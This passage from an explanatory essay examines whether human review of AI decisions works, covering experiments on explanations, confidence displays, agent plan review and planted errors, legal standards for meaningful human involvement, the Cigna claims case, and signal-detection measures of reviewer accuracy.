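Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did worse when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, they did about 5 per cent better on the AI's errors. Most people could recognise those errors without help, so they may have learned to trust the AI less.

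In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task, because reviewers then have little reason to use them. If an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, people should use it and catch more errors.

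To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted route to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the route instead of solving the maze.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people shown the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations. In further studies, the benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, as with a highlighted line rather than a written list of turns ("left, up, right"). People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right, which supports the idea that they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

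The maze explanations always contained visible proof of the error, which real explanations often lack. An explanation, like a summary, will probably leave out whatever the system overlooked, such as a supplier's promise to drop a delivery charge.

A better design would place the invoice, the order and the supplier's recent messages side by side. Checking an invoice took the office user three minutes because she had to look for the promise. If this display cut the time to 20 seconds, she could check all 25 invoices in about eight minutes instead of 75. The display would need to include recent messages even when the assistant considers them irrelevant.

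### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display helps reviewers decide what to check only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the AI made eight errors on 50 beer reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those 25 could have found those seven errors in half the time. But the researchers had first corrected the AI's poorly calibrated confidence scores, and checking this way would still have missed one error.

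Of the 90 people who mentioned the confidence scores when describing their approach, about a quarter followed the AI only above some threshold, usually between 80 and 100 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores improved their decisions, because everyone who saw a recommendation also saw its confidence score. In the experiment with meals, people who saw a warning when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect from showing confidence.

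People can doubt an AI's answer without knowing the right one. Bansal and colleagues tested a design that highlighted evidence for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites an earlier experiment on confidence scores, from which Zhang and colleagues concluded that getting people's trust to match the AI's reliability is not enough to improve their decisions.

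For the office assistant, a confidence display would probably help with an unclear invoice in Hungarian. It would help less with the 6.40 flight, because the assistant may have high confidence that it found the lowest fare but no record that its user prefers later flights.

### Reviewing the plan first

People could catch mistakes earlier if an agent showed them its plan before it started. Gaole He and colleagues tested this with 248 people and six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some people could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

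Editing helped with one faulty plan, which put two currency exchanges into a single step, so the agent always missed one. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, but 10 to 13 per cent did when they could edit it. People also made good plans worse. The three plans that started with the top score of 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 on average. In a simple alarm-setting task, the share of correct results dropped from around 90 to around 80 per cent.

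People were also poor judges of the plans. Three of the six were faulty, yet between 73 and 97 per cent of people trusted them, depending on the plan and the group. Being able to edit a plan did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones, and it made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating.

Even with a correct plan for a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the instructions. Among people who could correct the agent as it worked, 22 to 23 per cent got a correct result, compared with 3 to 6 per cent of those who couldn't. Over all six tasks, however, neither involving people in the planning nor letting them correct the agent as it worked consistently improved the results.

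The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. A current agent would probably write fewer faulty plans, so people would have less to fix and would be more likely to make a good plan worse. But all six tasks had a right answer, so the study provides little evidence about preferences. If the office assistant's plan was "find flights to Lyon and book the cheapest", its user might notice straight away that it had left out trains and prioritized price over sleep. She could fix both with one sentence. It may be best to show her the assumptions in a plan and leave the technical steps to the agent.

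### Planting errors for people to find

Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection software to insert fake guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. The screener marks what she sees, then learns whether she caught the fake. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), American aviation officials hoped this would make screeners more diligent and better at detecting threats.

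There is good reason to expect some benefit from planted threats. They make targets more common, which helped volunteers in the laboratory searches for tools, and they give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) states that the software increases screeners' attention and motivation. But its use at many airports doesn't prove that it helps screeners find real weapons. A fair test would compare screeners who see planted images with screeners who don't, using test weapons that inspectors carry through the checkpoint.

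The fakes also have to look real. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some planted images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. A screener might learn to spot bad editing instead of weapons. Similarly, if an office planted only invoices from invented suppliers, its clerks could learn to check only the supplier's name.

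Planted errors could also give a reviewer more reason to follow up on her doubts. In the earlier example, only about 15 per cent of the office user's doubts were justified. If the software adds 16 planted errors, and she is as likely to doubt them as real ones, the share rises to about 48 per cent. However, about 14 of the 18 errors she doubts would be planted, and she might start to treat checking as a game. If she misses a planted payment, the software must also stop it before any money leaves the account.

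Airports also use planted images to measure how many threats screeners miss, but a useful measurement doesn't have to improve anyone's performance.

### Why some designs change only confidence

People can catch an error when they notice something that doesn't fit, such as a difference from their own answer, a route through a wall or a message that contradicts an invoice. Designs that improved people's handling of errors made such conflicts easier to see. This may also be why people approved fewer unsafe requests when a prompt gave them the history and consequence of an action. An explanation that sounds equally reasonable for right and wrong answers contains no such conflict, so it can make both more convincing. That may be how the redesigned display of an agent's work raised people's confidence in wrong answers.

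Overall accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 84 per cent of the time. People accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, so they end up with the right answer 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 50, or 83.6 per cent of the time. A persuasive explanation then raises both acceptance rates by five points. People now catch only 45 per cent of the system's errors, but their accuracy rises to 0.84 × 95 + 0.16 × 45, or 87 per cent.

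This could explain a puzzling result in the 2026 meta-analysis, in which explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. People may have checked better, or they may just have agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were. To tell which, researchers need to report how often people accepted right answers and wrong answers separately. A company that wants people to follow a very accurate system might be happy either way, but it shouldn't describe the result as better oversight.

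### Will people get used to the friction?

Extra steps may make people check better at first and then become a habit. A clerk who must enter her own answer before seeing the system's can type anything and change it afterwards. If she has to wait 30 seconds, she can read her messages. If she has to click to see the recommendation, she may soon click without thinking.

The four experiments on forcing, explanations and plans can't resolve this objection, because each lasted a single session. The one with meals took about 15 minutes, those with reviews and law questions took 13 to 16 minutes on average, and the researchers allowed about 20 minutes for the mazes and 30 to 40 for the agent's plans. People who are new to a design, know they are in a study and may earn a bonus for good answers probably take the design more seriously than they would after three months of using it at work.

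CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study that used airport screeners' responses to planted threat images to measure their performance on the job. When the workload was high, the share of prohibited items they detected fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. Planted threats therefore did not keep attention steady even within a shift. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

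The airport study shows a decline within a shift, which could be due to tiredness. It doesn't show whether people get used to a design over months. To find out, an organisation could give a new design to a random half of its reviewers and compare the two halves in the first week and again after three months. Until someone does this, it seems wise to use friction sparingly. Designs that make checking easier are more likely to last, because busy people have a reason to keep using them.

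| Design | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait, or ask for the advice | The recommendation replaces the person's own thinking | People followed 48% of wrong recommendations instead of 64%, with no overall gain in accuracy | Takes time, seems more complex, and may lead people to reject good advice |
| Explanation that argues for the answer | The person can't see why the system chose it | No significant gain in accuracy over showing confidence alone; worse results on the AI's errors in two of three tasks | Can create unjustified trust |
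| Explanation that makes checking cheap | Checking takes too much effort | People accepted fewer wrong answers in large mazes, with no change in small and medium ones | Works only if the display reveals the error |
| Confidence display | The person doesn't know which answers to check | No significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis | Needs well-calibrated scores and misses confident errors |
| Plan review | The agent sets out to do the wrong thing | Correct results rose from 0% to 10–13% for one faulty plan, but good plans got worse | More mental demand, time pressure and frustration |
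| Planted errors | Real errors are too rare to hold attention | Indirect evidence only: volunteers missed 7% of common targets and 30% of rare ones | Extra checks, and fakes that must look real but do no harm |
| Separate tasks for person and AI | The person repeats work that the AI does better | Better combined results in the 2026 meta-analysis, but only as an association | Someone has to find out who is better at what |

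## How can one tell whether human oversight is real?

An organisation can adopt any of these designs and still have reviewers who approve whatever the system proposes. In the records, their approvals look the same as careful ones. Courts and regulators have to tell the two apart, because a person's rights can depend on whether a human really took part in a decision about them.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

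Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

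Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, putting an employee at the end of the process is an easy way to avoid it. The leading judgment on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA said that its business partners made the decisions, and it refused to disclose how it weighted the information, citing trade secrecy.

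The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not have explained it either, because banks generally don't have that information.

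The outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A human signature is therefore not enough to show that a human decided, but the judgment doesn't set out what a reviewer must do for the decision to count as theirs. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't by itself show whether the reviewer made the decision, since a bank employee could study every low-scoring application and still refuse nearly all of them.

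The United Kingdom describes the reviewer's role in more detail. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026. They allow most solely automated decisions but keep tighter restrictions on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. If the decision is significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

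The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, proposes a definition in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

- assess the decision while they can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
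- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks don't qualify, because the unchecked decisions would still have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a statutory code will follow and that courts will have to take it into account.

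The ICO's list covers most of the four conditions for meaningful involvement, but it omits the last, which is that the reviewer would actually change a wrong decision. A trained reviewer with full authority could follow every point on the list and still miss most errors.

The British rules also give employers a reason to overstate a human reviewer's part in a decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, explains that human review can be a legal duty in itself and also helps determine whether the law treats a decision as solely automated. An employer that can show meaningful human involvement therefore avoids the special safeguards for automated decisions, although other duties of review and transparency often remain.

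*Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO looked at believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads all the green applications and some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button. Human involvement can therefore be missing for the candidates who most need it, even when successful candidates receive it.

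### Awareness of automation bias

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of the system. Its rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit assessment. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to detect problems;
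- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate confirmation is important because pairs of students who worked side by side in Skitka's experiment made about as many errors as students who worked alone.

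*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch errors that remain despite those requirements, and these are likely to be the rare and subtle ones that people find hardest to notice.

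*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer must clear in an hour. The Act does separately require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Still, an inspector would struggle to prove that someone was insufficiently "aware" of the bias. Awareness may not be enough either, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

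National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For many systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start in 2028.

California's rules come closest to describing what a reviewer must do. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no one meets this standard, from January 2027 the business must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out. It often need not offer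 the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision.

All four sets of rules concern the reviewer's powers, knowledge or conduct, but none sets a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusal. According to ProPublica, internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described approving refusals in batches, without opening the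 patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent just one minute on each, they would have needed 5,000.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine, relatively inexpensive procedures, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. These points bear on how much harm the refusals did, although a patient who has already had a test may still have to pay for it. But they don't show that a doctor assessed each claim. If the matching rule was accurate, most of the refusals may have been correct, but the doctor's signature would have added almost nothing to that accuracy.

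The case also shows that oversight can fail without sophisticated AI. The doctors were qualified and presumably had the authority to pay a claim. But nobody can consult a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so they could not have applied their training to individual claims.

### Does a reviewer protect people or the system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed and controversial algorithms. A government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the human who checks its output. For example, a welfare office that could never justify letting software cut someone's benefits may find it easier to introduce the same software if a caseworker signs off on each decision.

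Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopts the algorithm. This moves the burden of proof from the person who has to find each error to the institution that wants to use the system. Green doesn't conclude that governments should fully automate these decisions.

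A nominal reviewer can also be blamed when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

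The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits part of her account. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly to blame, but she had no control over how Uber programmed the car or supervised its drivers. Similarly, an office manager might respond to a wrongful payment by disciplining the clerk who had 36 seconds to approve it.

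Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors, it gives people someone to appeal to. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should be able to challenge significant decisions that AI makes about them. A complaint also makes the reviewer's task easier, because the person can say what went wrong and supply evidence the system didn't have.

Suppose a system makes 500 decisions and 20 are wrong. If half of the people given a wrong decision appeal, and so do one in twenty of the others, the reviewer receives 34 appeals. Ten of these, or about 29 per cent, concern wrong decisions, compared with 4 per cent of all decisions. She therefore has far fewer cases to read and much more reason to read each one closely.

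This reply is a persuasive case for appeals, but it doesn't justify rubber-stamping the original decision. It also leaves out everybody who doesn't appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal against one type of PxDx refusal. A right to contest helps only people who know about the decision, suspect it is wrong and have the energy to fight it. If the same hurried reviewer handles the appeal, they may simply sign off on the decision again without examining it properly.

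### Overseers and biased advice

Lawmakers often expect human oversight to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had them make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

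The professionals followed AI advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased, according to a 2024 conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was biased. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but some remained (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The professionals' own biases still affected their choices. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may not have thought that correcting discrimination was their job.

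The Commission's two public accounts of the study seem to conflict, but both are compatible with the 55 per cent. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while according to the 2025 account they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Someone who ignored the advice when choosing between two candidates would still agree with it about half the time.

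These professionals rejected 45 per cent of recommendations, but they rejected fair advice as often as unfair advice. A regulator who saw only the overall rate might have concluded that oversight was working well. To protect people from a biased system, overseers have to reject its unfair recommendations more often than its fair ones.

### Feeling careful, checking and finding the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) separate three things that people often conflate when discussing oversight. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the check did not detect. The participants knew that the check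 covered only basic functions.

| Kind of oversight | What it means | Result for 71 tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How careful and successful people think they were | In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioural | What they visibly did to check the work | In 65 tasks, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one |
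| Effective | Whether they found and fixed the defect | They succeeded in 28 tasks (39 per cent) |

Nearly everyone checked, but most still missed the defect. According to the records, people did only generic checks in 23 tasks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, they tested something relevant to the task's requirements, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect. People recognised the defect in 30 tasks, fixed it in 26, and resolved another two in other ways.

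In one task, an agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal the error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a reviewer has to think about how the code might be wrong. If the log records only "reviewer ran a test", someone reading it can't tell whether the test could have caught the error.

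Confidence ratings were almost no help in telling whether people had fixed a silent defect, because their average confidence was nearly as high when they missed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A manager could not use such ratings to compare two employees, because one may simply give herself higher marks.

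After three tasks, people saw how their solutions had performed. They then resolved 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. The feedback or practice could explain the improvement. Their confidence did not become noticeably more accurate.

A visible failure may also have made people more alert, though only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the evidence is only suggestive.

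The study shows that confidence and activity can both be high when oversight fails. Its overall figure of 39 per cent is not an estimate of how many errors programmers miss at work, because the tasks were short and the defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The researchers could measure effective oversight because they knew where the defects were. An organisation can do the same by planting errors among real cases. It also has to count the sound cases that the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) holds that effective oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

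Suppose that a reviewer receives 500 cases, of which 20 contain planted errors and 480 are sound. She rejects 8 of the 20 and 24 of the 480. This gives three rates:

- The hit rate, *H*, is the share of errors that she rejects: 8/20, or 0.40.
- The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound cases that she rejects: 24/480, or 0.05.
- The override rate is the share of all cases that she rejects: 32/500, or 6.4 per cent.

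Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, combines *H* and *F* into a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Bad cases look worse on average, but the impressions overlap, and she rejects any case that looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of bad and sound cases, in standard deviations:

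*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. For this reviewer, *z*(0.40) is about −0.25 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64, so *d′* is about 1.4. A reviewer who can't tell bad cases from sound ones has a *d′* of zero.

| Reviewer | Errors rejected, out of 20 | Sound cases rejected, out of 480 | Override rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 8 | 24 | 6.4% | 1.4 |
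| Someone who rejects at random | 1.3 on average | 30.7 on average | 6.4% | 0 |
| A stricter reviewer | 14 | 96 | 22% | 1.4 |
| A perfect reviewer | 20 | 0 | 4% | Too high to calculate |

The random reviewer, who reads nothing, overrides decisions as often as the first reviewer, and the perfect reviewer does so less often than either. If an organisation set its staff a target of overriding 6 per cent of decisions, they could meet it by choosing decisions at random.

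The stricter reviewer rejects cases on weaker suspicion but is no better at telling good cases from bad. She catches six more errors and wrongly rejects 72 more sound cases, so her approach is better only if a missed error does more than 12 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. That may be true of fraudulent payments but not of lunch invitations. Sensitivity doesn't show whether the reviewer has set her threshold in the right place, so it can't replace the two rates it is calculated from.

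Twenty planted errors also give only a rough measurement. The reviewer caught 8 of the 20, so her true hit rate could plausibly be from 22 to 61 per cent, which puts *d′* between about 0.9 and 1.9. That range is enough to show that she isn't rejecting at random, but too wide to rank her against a colleague who caught ten. If some of the 480 "sound" cases contain mistakes that nobody has found, a few of her false alarms may have been correct.

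### What review time and agreement rates can show

Organisations rarely plant errors to test reviewers, but their software usually records how long each review took and whether the reviewer agreed with the system. These records are more useful for detecting false oversight than for confirming that oversight is real.

A very short review time can prove that no proper check took place. If it takes 20 seconds to open and read a claim, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on it has not read it. A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. In the programming study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defects, so the gap doesn't show that slower checking would have found more of them.

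On-screen activity can also be a misleading sign of oversight. When people resolved a silent defect, they spent about 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it. Those who resolved it may have been reading or thinking. Software that flags reviewers for not typing could therefore penalise careful ones.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong, so the 93 per cent acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts can't show how many users were paying attention. They become more useful once an independent audit has estimated the error rate. If 4 per cent of a system's decisions are wrong and its reviewer overrides 0.5 per cent, she catches at most one error in eight. But a high override rate doesn't show that she is catching errors. If she overrides 6.4 per cent of decisions, she might be catching every error or none.

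Near-total agreement with a system can still justify a closer look. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's early view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions may then count as solely automated. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that they could override the system without being penalised. A company that questions staff about every override but never about an approval will probably get high agreement, however good its staff are.

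An auditor should also look at these figures separately for each kind of outcome. Suppose a hiring manager spends five minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 80 red ones. Her average of 62 seconds per candidate might look acceptable in a compliance report, but it would hide how briefly she considered the 80 people she rejected.
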